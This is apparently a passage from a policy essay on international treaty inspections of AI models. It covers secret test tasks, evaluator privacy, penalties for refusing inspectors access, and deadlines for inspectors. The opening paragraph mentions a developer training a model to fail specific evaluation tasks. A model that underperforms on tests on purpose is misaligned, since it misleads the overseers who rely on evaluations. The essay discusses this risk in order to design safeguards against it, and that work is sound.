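Secret test tasks would support the last two steps. METR gave them a low priority because a developer can get a poor score without knowing the tasks. It recognised one exception, where a developer trains a capable model to fail those specific tasks. That seems unlikely between friendly institutions, but rival governments would worry about it, and keeping the tasks secret is an easy precaution.

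*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, because people can't fully trust an evaluation if the developer can watch it. Under a treaty, the developer would want to protect its model's weights, and the challenging government would want to protect its elicitation technique, which might be useful for attacks. Inspectors could run the model and the technique on isolated computers that neither side controls, although it would be hard to build computers that both governments trust.

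The duty has little effect without a penalty for refusing access. If inspectors who lack access have to report "not reached", a developer with something to hide will always refuse. Refusal should instead lead to a finding of "not ruled out", and training should stop until the inspectors get access. The developer would then gain from refusing only if it expected inspection to produce a worse result.

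The penalty should match what the developer withheld. Refusing to hand over the weights for fine-tuning leaves a lot of doubt and would justify a halt. Refusing one extra run might justify only a bigger margin. A lost log or a failed server counts as a refusal only if it keeps happening. If the host state's secrecy laws block access, the evidence is affected in the same way, so the halt should apply even though the developer isn't at fault.

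Inspectors need a deadline as well, or they could halt a model by working slowly. The EU code's 20 business days would be a reasonable starting point for a single round of tests. If the developer has met its duty and the inspectors haven't finished in time, the finding would use the developer's own score plus the larger margin for results nobody has repeated.
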